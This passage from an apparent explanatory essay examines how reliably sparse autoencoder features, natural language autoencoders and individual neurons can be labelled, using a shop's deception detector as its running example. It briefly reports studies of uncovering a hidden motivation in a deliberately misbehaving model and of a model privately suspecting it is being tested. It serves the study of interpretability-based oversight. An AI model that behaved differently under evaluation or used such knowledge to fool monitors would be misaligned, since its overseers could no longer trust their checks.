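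Kim and colleagues worry that when language models both write and grade the labels, nobody notices the errors they share. They had three language models label each of 16,384 features, scored the labels in three ways, and sent human experts the cases that most needed checking. The experts could record why a label had failed. Some labels missed a pattern in spelling or grammar, and others missed the topic or tone. In other cases the SAE was at fault, because the feature had no coherent pattern or because two features divided one concept arbitrarily. Checking whether three language models agree helps find doubtful labels, but since such models learn from similar text, their agreement is closer to what Campbell and Fiske called reliability than to validity.

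### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known label, "Golden Gate Bridge", belongs to feature 31,164,353 in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE. Nearly all the texts on which this feature is most active mention the bridge. To check the label, the researchers had another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well it fitted about 1,000 cases in which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the feature cleanly identifies the text). They checked some of the ratings by hand. The strongest activations all fitted the label very well.

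The feature was also active on pictures of the bridge, although the researchers had trained the SAE only on text. They then tested it on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they show, this feature had the highest average activity. The English phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" was missing from these tests, so the feature can't simply detect those words. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its maximum activity, the model described itself as the bridge.

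The ratings measure *precision*, the share of active cases that fit the label. The researchers had more difficulty measuring *recall*, the share of fitting cases on which the feature is active, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check of it. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a blog post, suggests a simple further test: search a large body of text for the exact phrase "Golden Gate Bridge" and record how often the feature is inactive.

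Templeton and colleagues chose this feature because it was easy to interpret, so it shows that an SAE can find a feature with a good name but not that most names are this good. They ran more demanding tests on a feature whose strongest examples involved errors in computer code. It was active on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in three programming languages. It was inactive when the same misspelling appeared in ordinary English, which ruled out the label "typing mistakes". It was also active when a program divided by zero, which ruled out "typing mistakes in code".

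### Strong and weak activations

As the Golden Gate feature's activity weakens, the texts that activate it shift from the bridge to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. According to the blog post, the bridge is irrelevant to a typical text where the feature is active at all, judging by Templeton and colleagues' own ratings. The post puts the share of activations that fit the label at less than 10 per cent, a figure estimated by eye from a published graph.

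Templeton and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most. Suppose a feature is active on 100 tokens, with an activation of 1 on 90 of them and 50 on the other 10. A label that fits only those 10 describes 10 per cent of the cases but about 85 per cent of the total activation. Whether the weak activations matter depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what the feature contributes at its strongest can mostly ignore them, but the shop can't, because its alarm needs a threshold. A low threshold would flag many irrelevant messages, and a high one would miss any deception that activates the feature only weakly.

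Researchers can reduce this problem by also showing the labeller weak examples. For each feature, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the feature's range of activity. It took the test examples from separate articles and included harder negative cases, in which the feature was inactive but another feature with a similar direction was active. Two language models from different companies each wrote labels and tested the other's.

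### The same neuron in different texts

The strongest examples also depend on which texts the researchers search. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model. Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer seemed to be about the meanings of song titles. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the strongest examples suggested a concept unrelated to song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third.

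According to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023), the neurons in this study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four data sets. Anyone who had used only one of the data sets would have found a convincing pattern and had no reason to doubt it. SAEs are meant to separate mixed patterns like these, so their features may change less from one data set to another. But the strongest examples in any data set show only what the feature responds to in that data set.

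### Feature absorption

A feature with a sensible label can also fail to activate on some cases the label covers, because a more specific feature activates instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* and attribute it to the sparsity penalty.

In the example with two neurons, the SAE used two features for the word "short", with a penalty of 2λ. It can lower the penalty by changing the second feature's direction from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so that this feature rebuilds "short" by itself. The feature's activity is 1 and its direction has a length of √2, so the penalty falls to about 1.41λ. Encoder weights of (1, −1) then make the first feature inactive on "short" (1 − 1 = 0) but keep it active on "sand" (1 − 0 = 1). The SAE still rebuilds both words exactly and has a lower loss, but its "starts with S" feature now means "starts with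 S, except for the word 'short'".

This can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trained a small SAE on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature did not activate when both were present.

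The same pattern appeared in Gemma 2 2B, a language model made by Google. One feature in an early layer looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.81, about what a detector with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70 would score. The feature did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe could identify its first letter from the activations.

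Another feature was active on "short" and its variants. Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but the feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Setting it to zero greatly reduced the model's preference for S over other letters. When the researchers removed the "starts with S" part of its direction beforehand, setting it to zero had no significant effect. So the model's information about the first letter of "short" came through a feature whose natural label would be "short".

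Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not eliminate it. They tested spelling, where the right answer for every word is known, and *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the first-letter task to measure absorption. It is therefore unclear how often absorption affects abstract concepts such as deception, but the argument about the penalty applies to them too. If an SAE learned a feature for false delivery updates, that feature could absorb the "deception" direction, and the general deception feature would then not activate on the messages the shop wants to catch.

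Most scoring methods would probably miss this. They compare passages where the feature is active with random passages where it is not. Few random passages contain a false delivery update, so the missing cases would hardly affect the score.

### One concept, many features

Absorption leaves gaps in what a feature covers, and a concept can be spread across many features. In December 2025, Mueller and colleagues measured the extent of this using sentences whose concepts they controlled. They used grammar rules to generate 382,884 training sentences, each with a known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They could also set how often two concepts, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They then trained SAEs on the activations that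 these sentences produced in two language models.

Features generally matched no more than one of the four concepts, which supports labeling a feature with a single concept. But each concept was spread over many features. A classifier that predicted a concept from the SAE's features kept improving noticeably until it had at least ten of them. Someone who treated one "science" feature as the model's science detector would therefore miss much of what the SAE had captured about science.

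Most SAEs, like the probes in the same study, did worse at correlations above about 0.5. One kind of SAE, which learns from differences between pairs of sentences, kept performing well until the correlation reached 1. Probes trained on the correct labels did better than SAEs overall, so the researchers recommend supervised methods when the concept is already known.

The sentences were artificial and varied in only four respects. A feature that matched "science" and none of the other three concepts could still have responded to something unlabelled, such as long words. Matching one concept also didn't mean that a feature controlled only that concept, because changing one feature often altered several concepts.

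### What a "deception" label leaves open

Researchers have tested labels for abstract concepts less than the label for a bridge. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of SAE features points out that researchers rarely check whether a "deception" feature stays inactive on sarcasm, fiction and hypothetical questions. Showing that the feature is active on deceptive texts is circular if researchers used those same texts to name it. The feature might instead respond to formal language with many negations, and the texts that activate it most strongly might not be enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

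The *Case Study* concludes that evidence for most SAE features is weak, which seems fair for labels that have only been scored automatically. But it understates how strong the evidence can be. Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error feature with the kind of contrast the paper calls for, and similar tests of a deception feature would need only a collection of suitable texts.

### Natural language autoencoders

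A short label has to describe a feature everywhere the feature is active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that instead describes the activations at one particular token, in a few short paragraphs of ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives the activations h and writes a description z. The *reconstructor* produces activations R(z) from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the squared error ‖h − R(z)‖² small.

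Two untrained copies produce nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on another language model's summaries of the text leading up to each token. The reconstructions then explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent.

The descriptions have helped researchers investigate why models misbehave. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, which led the researchers to look for faulty training data. They found examples with the question translated into English but the answer left in the original language. In another test, an automated investigator had to discover the hidden motivation of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that,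 without access to the training data, the investigator succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent of the time without one.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that the description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that the description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "the parcel is lost" whenever the activations represented a late parcel, and "the parcel is late" whenever they represented a lost one. The reconstructor would learn the swap and rebuild the activations perfectly, even though every description was false.

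Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French and shuffling their order. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the information depends little on exact wording and isn't in a code hidden in word choice. These tests wouldn't detect the swapped parcels, though, because a false description remains false when it is paraphrased, translated or reordered.

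They also checked the descriptions against the text the model had read, and found many false claims. One description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Claims were more often true when they were about general themes rather than details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. The researchers therefore recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

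In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four NLAs that Anthropic had released for public models. They had a language model split each description into separate claims and compare them with the source text. For each of the four NLAs, more than 75 per cent of the claims contradicted the text or lacked support in it. In one case, the text gave a singer's real name and the description gave several invented ones. However, another language model given only the descriptions picked the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96 per cent of the time.

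When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs, unsupported claims became more common as the reconstructions improved. In Anthropic's models, the rate of false claims had stayed roughly flat. The two teams used different models and different checks, so it isn't clear whether better reconstruction generally makes the problem worse, but neither result suggests that better reconstruction solves it.

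The 75 per cent figure doesn't measure how often an NLA is wrong about the activations. A model writing a couplet may already represent the rhyme it will use, so a description of that plan could be correct even though the text so far doesn't support it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by judging each claim separately on stories and marketplace scenes built from templates, where the true content of every activation is known.

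Claims about what a model believes are the hardest to check. NLA descriptions sometimes suggest that Claude suspects it is being tested when its written output doesn't mention this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can't observe the suspicion directly, so they changed conditions that should affect it. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in safety tests than in ordinary use. Rewriting the test questions to look realistic usually reduced these mentions and never increased them. The mentions also became more common when the researchers added a direction for "being tested" to the activations, and less common when they subtracted it.

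These results are better evidence than a plausible description alone, because the predictions could have failed. However, they don't fully distinguish suspecting a test from thinking about tests. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding conversations, and in both the user was designing an evaluation.

### What a well-tested label would require

Before testing a label, researchers have to say what it covers. The shop must decide, for example, whether "deception" includes honest mistakes. It then needs messages chosen because the concept is present or absent, and not because the feature is active, since only these can reveal the cases it misses. The messages should come from the setting where the shop will use the feature, and none of them should have helped to name it. Some should closely resemble deception, so that each rival label predicts a different result:

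| Test messages | What a surprising result would suggest |
|---|---|
| Short, polite, false messages about parcels | If the feature is silent, it misses the cases the shop cares about most |
| True messages with the same wording | If it is active, it responds to the wording |
| False messages about refunds | If it is silent, it may respond only to parcels |
| Spy novels and warnings about fraud | If it is active, it responds to the topic of deceit |
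| Sarcasm and hypothetical questions | If it is active, it may respond to anything that isn't literally true |
| Honest mistakes | If it is active, it responds to falsehood whatever the intention |

People who don't know how active the feature was on each message should judge the messages against the order records. The shop should report precision and recall at the threshold it plans to use, along with results for shuffled labels and simple rules, such as searching for the word "sorry". It should also examine weak activations separately, because an average can hide where the label stops fitting.

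The number of test messages matters too. If the feature is active on all 100 false parcel messages in a random sample, the shop can be about 95 per cent confident that the feature misses fewer than 3 per cent of such messages. If the sample had only ten messages and no misses, the miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent at the same confidence level. Passing all these tests would establish only fit and tracking, since none of them involves changing the feature to see whether the model uses it.

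## Do learned features belong to the model or to the method that found them?

A feature can pass every test of its label without being one of the units the model computes with. Suppose a network recognises animals by fifty attributes, such as long necks, hooves and spots. It stores each attribute as a direction of length 1, at right angles to all the others. Every animal has exactly twenty attributes, so the activations for a giraffe are the sum of twenty directions. Later layers use the attributes separately, and no part of the network treats "giraffe" as a unit. For example, one layer might use the long neck to compute whether the animal can eat from tall trees.

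An SAE trained on these activations could learn the fifty attributes and rebuild a giraffe from twenty features, each with an activity of 1, at a penalty of 20λ. It could instead learn one feature whose direction is the sum of the giraffe's twenty. That direction has a length of √20, so the reconstruction is still perfect but the penalty falls to about 4.5λ. The encoder can use the same sum as its weights, with a constant of −19. The feature's activity is then 20 − 19 = 1 for a giraffe and 0 for any other animal, which shares at most 19 of the giraffe's attributes. If the SAE has enough features for one per animal, training favours a list of animals over the list of attributes that the network uses.

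The "giraffe" feature is active on every giraffe and on nothing else, so its label would get a perfect score. But the feature exists because the data contain giraffes and because the SAE's loss is lower when it uses fewer features. So when the network first encounters an okapi, it could infer a lot about the animal from its attributes while every animal feature in the SAE remained inactive.

### Different seeds and sizes

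If an SAE finds the model's own features, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find them again. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting values. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only about 30 per cent of their features.

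Agreement between seeds shows reliability, in Campbell and Fiske's terms, but not validity. Two SAEs can have low overlap even when all their features are real. If the layer had 440,000 real features and each SAE found 131,000 of them at random, the two would share about 30 per cent. High overlap doesn't prove that the features belong to the model, because the giraffe feature could appear with every seed simply because the same giraffes are in the data each time.

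Song, Muhamed and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2025 position paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They propose pairing each feature in one SAE with a feature in another and averaging the pairs' cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two at right angles. With suitable design choices, the average reached 0.80 on a language model's activations. This doesn't contradict the 30 per cent figure, because the two measure different things. An average of 0.80 could mean that four-fifths of the pairs are identical and the rest unrelated, or that every pair is only roughly alike.

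The features also depend on how many the researcher asks for. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues moved features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction because they captured information the smaller SAE had missed. Others could replace features it already had. The researchers then trained another SAE on the larger SAE's directions, and it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A larger SAE has room for a feature for the whole concept, while a smaller one has to represent it with features for the parts. Neither size is obviously the right one, and the training loss doesn't measure which of them matches the steps of the model's computation.

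### Networks with random weights

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so any features found in it can't be things it learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on such networks in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The features they found often had automatic labelling scores similar to those of features from trained networks.

An SAE can pick up patterns in the text even from a random network, because the network still turns the same word into the same numbers at its first step, and similar passages still produce similar activations further on. A feature for the word "Tuesday" could therefore come from the text alone, but a feature for false delivery updates would be much harder to get this way. An average label score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feature.

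Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, compare such results to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions, because it ran many comparisons without correcting for their number. Méloux and colleagues want interpretability researchers to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error, and to test it against a stated alternative. For a feature, one such alternative is that a random method would have produced an equally convincing one.

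### Recovering known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran two tests of this kind. The first used artificial data with known features, as Elhage and colleagues had, but with far more features than dimensions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each artificial list of activations by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, which should have helped them recover the original directions.

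The researchers compared four popular designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of features active on every sample. BatchTopK fixes only the average number per sample across a batch, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka trains small dictionaries nested inside larger ones.

When all the true features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although their reconstructions explained about 67 per cent of the variance. In the BatchTopK SAE, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from directions that don't match the true features, even when those features are recoverable, as TopK showed they were here.

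Korznikov and colleagues then made some features much more common than others, as they are in real language models. The frequencies ranged from about 1 sample in 16 to about 1 in 300,000. All four designs now explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common.

Counting features overstates how much the SAEs missed, because they missed most of the features but a smaller share of the activity in the data. With those frequencies, the most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all activity, and the most common 43 per cent account for almost 99 per cent. But the SAEs can still miss rare concepts. A feature present in 1 sample out of 500 would be about 35 per cent of the way down the list, common enough for TopK to recover but much too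 rare for the other three.

The true features in these data occurred independently of each other, unlike real concepts. On separate artificial data with correlated features, TopK again did best. At a setting of 20 active features, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the rest.

### Partly random autoencoders

Real language models have no answer key, so for the second test Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with deliberately handicapped ones. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, and built three baselines:

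- *Frozen decoder*: every feature's direction keeps its random starting value. The encoder, which decides when the feature is active, still learns.
- *Soft-frozen decoder*: the direction may move, but its cosine similarity with the starting value must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.
- *Frozen encoder*: the encoder weights stay random. Training sets only each feature's threshold and direction.

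If the usual scores measure real discoveries, the ordinary SAEs should easily beat all three. The researchers used four scores. The first was explained variance. The second was how accurately automatic labels predicted which passages activated a feature. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5. The third, *sparse probing*, picks the single feature that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones, and measures how accurately it tells them apart. Guessing again scores 0.5. The fourth, *causal editing*, replaces some feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit should change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, but leave its answer for which language Parisians speak as French. The score is the average of how well the edit changes the one fact and how well it preserves the others.

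The paper's main claim is that the baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline did as well on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.87 on labels, against 0.90 for trained SAEs, and 0.73 on causal editing, against 0.72. A frozen decoder scored 0.69 on sparse probing, against 0.72.

The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active features, including two stricter versions of the soft-frozen decoder. All of them started from directions drawn uniformly at random. Training can set the component of each direction that is at right angles to its starting value, and the second column gives the maximum length of that component for a direction of length 1.

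| SAE | Free part | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| Soft-frozen, 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| Soft-frozen, 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| Soft-frozen, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Fully trained | No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Frozen encoder | No limit | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

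The frozen decoder did somewhat better when its random directions followed the spread of the real activations. Its explained variance rose to 0.570 and its sparse probing score rose to 0.692, which is the 0.69 reported in the headline.

An edit that changes nothing still scores about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score also rewards leaving other facts alone. The frozen decoder's gain over 0.5 was just over a quarter of the trained SAE's, and the frozen encoder's was nearly two-thirds. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, every SAE, including the trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.54. One baseline on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, against 0.527 for the trained version. The similar scores on those layers are mainly evidence that no SAE edited facts well there.

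The trained SAEs were also better more often than the word "match" suggests. They explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of 30 on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each comparison used three seeds, so a difference that wasn't significant could still be real.

### How much can a nearly fixed direction learn?

An obvious objection to the soft-frozen decoder is that a cosine similarity of 0.8 leaves a lot of room. A direction d of length 1 that meets the limit can be

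d = 0.8r + 0.6u

where r is the random starting direction and u is any direction of length 1 at right angles to it. Training can choose u. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so almost any concept's direction is nearly at right angles to r. If training points u at the concept, the feature's similarity to it rises from about 0.02 to about 0.6.

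Korznikov and colleagues calculate in reply that a given feature's true direction has a less than 10⁻³¹⁵ chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 random starting points. The soft-frozen SAE therefore can't learn the exact direction of an arbitrary concept, but a feature may not need the exact direction to be useful. When they tightened the limit to 0.9 and 0.95, sparse probing and causal editing scores hardly fell, which they take as evidence that those scores are insensitive to whether the SAE has learned anything.

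The frozen decoder's results suggest a different reading, at least for causal editing. Giving the decoder a free part of only 0.31 raises the score from 0.562 to 0.681, which closes three-quarters of the gap to the trained SAE. Explained variance also rises, from 0.430 to 0.691. A small learned component seems to account for most of the gain from training, so the soft-frozen SAE isn't a random baseline on these two measures.

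Sparse probing results don't follow this pattern, since the frozen decoder did slightly better than all the soft-frozen ones. A likely reason is that sparse probing, like the label scores, depends only on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it learns freely even when the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen. A label score of 0.87 for a soft-frozen SAE therefore doesn't show that a random pattern of activity can get a good label.

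The frozen encoder is the fairer test of that, since its patterns of activity are close to random. Only about 30 per cent of its features had label scores above 0.7, while the trained SAE's average score was 0.90. That is still a lot of convincing labels for features that nobody trained to respond to anything. On sparse probing, the frozen encoder achieved over 60 per cent of the trained SAE's improvement over guessing. This may be the same problem as with the dead salmon. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will correlate with a concept by chance.

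They describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves, which seems right. A label score or a sparse probing score means little without a frozen encoder's score to compare it with.

Their paper also offers a possible explanation for the disagreement between seeds. In one ordinary SAE, the explained variance reached 0.80 after 5 per cent of the training, close to its final 0.86, while most of the directions were still near their random starting values. If many features stay near their starting values, SAEs with different starting values will end up with different features. The explanation is still a conjecture, because the measurements cover only the first tenth of training.

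### Neurons as the model's own units

One way to avoid the problem is to study units that the model already has. Most of a language model's neurons are in blocks called MLPs. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the result, to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Training the model sets all of these weights, so a neuron doesn't depend on an SAE's seed, size or penalty. Researchers mostly gave up on neurons because so many looked polysemantic, and superposition offered an explanation.

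Several studies have recently reopened the question. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons give descriptions as sparse as those from SAEs, and trace some behaviours to circuits of about 100 neurons. The public argument began in October 2026 with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* by Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire. Cammarata worked on some of the studies that first persuaded people that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, and now thinks those studies misread the evidence.

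The early evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier. Its most famous polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks that this neuron detects a V shape found in both. In another early example, the network seemed to store a car feature across several dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata re-examined it and found that no later neuron reads that combination.

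Cammarata also retrained the classifier with newer architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100 per cent in the new version. The strongest part of this work compares networks across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition explains polysemantic neurons, neurons in networks with too little room should respond to unrelated things. On Cammarata's account, this prediction failed. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, while those in the larger networks covered narrower ones, such as particular kinds of car.

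The essay gives estimates for language models from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. A neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and Cammarata counts each sign, or *pole*, separately. By these estimates, roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. The models, tools and standard of success have all changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much of the increase is due to the neurons themselves.

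*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, came out in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. The researchers first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations to zero for each token, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

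The researchers then traced what drives each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped these circuits into *modes*, or distinct roles. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more effect than the others. AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways. A language model given a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. When the researchers removed a neuron and put back activations simulated from its description, they repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron was strongly active. New text written from the descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to achieve with a vague or mistaken description.

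*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, examines what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active both on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from these inputs, but in both cases it adds the name "John" to the output. An automatic description based on the texts that activate the neuron doesn't mention the name.

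Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved mostly stood for related concepts.

### Is there still superposition?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. There is much more need to compress in the residual stream. In Gemma 2 2B, for example, all 26 layers write to the same 2,304 numbers. Superposition everywhere, including the neurons, would cause too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. If Linsefors is right, we can't tell from Cammarata's neurons whether SAEs are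 needed for the residual stream, where Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs.

Sceptics of the essay have mostly accepted that its observations are interesting but questioned how significant they are. *Media Monitor* paraphrases three reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works, and thought the essay would give the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the study of "mine" and "yours" in the Othello network, found the work interesting but did not think it greatly changed the overall state of interpretability.

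Potts isn't defending SAEs here. In an earlier satirical verse, *Methodological disaster zone*, he mocks them as close relatives of much older statistical techniques and predicts that "Causal methods gonna win".

Hilton's 0.01 per cent and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron does without knowing what the neurons compute together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within Goodfire's limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because larger models have so many more neurons. The number also rose with size in the three other families of dense models (those that are not mixture-of-experts).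 Even with a perfect description of every neuron, nobody could follow 286,000 of them to explain one token.

The same post qualifies Goodfire's figure. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, about 7.8 per cent, but left alone a shared expert that is active on every token. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity of expert neurons came from the router, which sends each expert a narrow range of tokens. Grouping the tokens by a simple statistical method instead made the neurons look almost as selective. The researchers haven't yet checked this on the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

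### What counts as one concept?

The share of neurons with "one job" depends on what counts as a job. Cammarata describes a neuron that began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then came to detect "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this growth *recursive generalization* and attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to it. Someone who watched the neuron develop would see one job with an offshoot, while someone who saw only the finished neuron would see a spelling pattern and a phrase about home repairs. The John neuron likewise has one job if judged by its output and two if judged by its inputs.

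This flexibility is risky because a determined person can find a link between almost any two things. Cats and cars share a V shape, but both are also symmetrical, have a pair of eyes or headlights, and often appear in driveways. The V-shape explanation can be tested if it predicts something new. For example, the neuron should respond to an open book seen from the end, and should stop responding to a cat whose ears and muzzle no longer form a V. Cammarata puts little weight on the exact percentage and thinks the reason two things share a neuron matters more. That is reasonable if the aim is to refute the idea that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. But whether "diy" and "do it yourself" count as the same thing matters a great deal to someone who wants to use a neuron as a detector, as the online shop would.

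Weak activations widen the concept further. Cammarata notes that a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active on stories about other voyages and on steam engines, and that a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active on the people around him. Counting only strong activations in the small samples examined most closely, the essay estimates that closer to 97 per cent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Tigges and colleagues found that the more strongly a neuron is active, the more precisely they could describe it and the more the model depends on it. Templeton and colleagues defended the Golden Gate Bridge feature in the same way, but the defence now has the support of a direct test, in which the model performed almost as well on average without the weak activations. Weak activations could still matter in a few cases that an average over ordinary text wouldn't reveal.

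The 95 per cent accuracy also comes from an easy comparison with random text. Suppose a neuron responds to any famous shipwreck and its description reads "the *Titanic*". Most of the passages that activate it would mention the *Titanic*, because people write about that ship more than any other, and hardly any random passage would mention a wreck. The description would score very well even though it is too narrow. Testing it on passages about the *Lusitania* would reveal the mistake. A neuron that does represent the *Titanic* is also likely to activate weakly on such passages, so a test against random text leaves out the cases where the description is least reliable.

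The choice of texts matters for the other results too. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's findings rest on, and lists some harder ones, including patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, strings of nonsense, system prompts, and attempts to trick the model into misbehaving. The writer suggests judging any explanation by whether it predicts the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does.

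If each of the fifty animal attributes had its own neuron, studying the network's neurons could avoid the SAE's mistake by identifying the attributes and not giraffes. But the shop wants to detect deception, and there may be no neuron for that. If the model's false parcel messages come from many neurons acting together, each with a harmless function such as recalling delivery times or choosing a polite phrase, the shop could describe each neuron accurately and still have no alarm for deception.

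## If editing a feature changes behaviour, has its meaning been shown?

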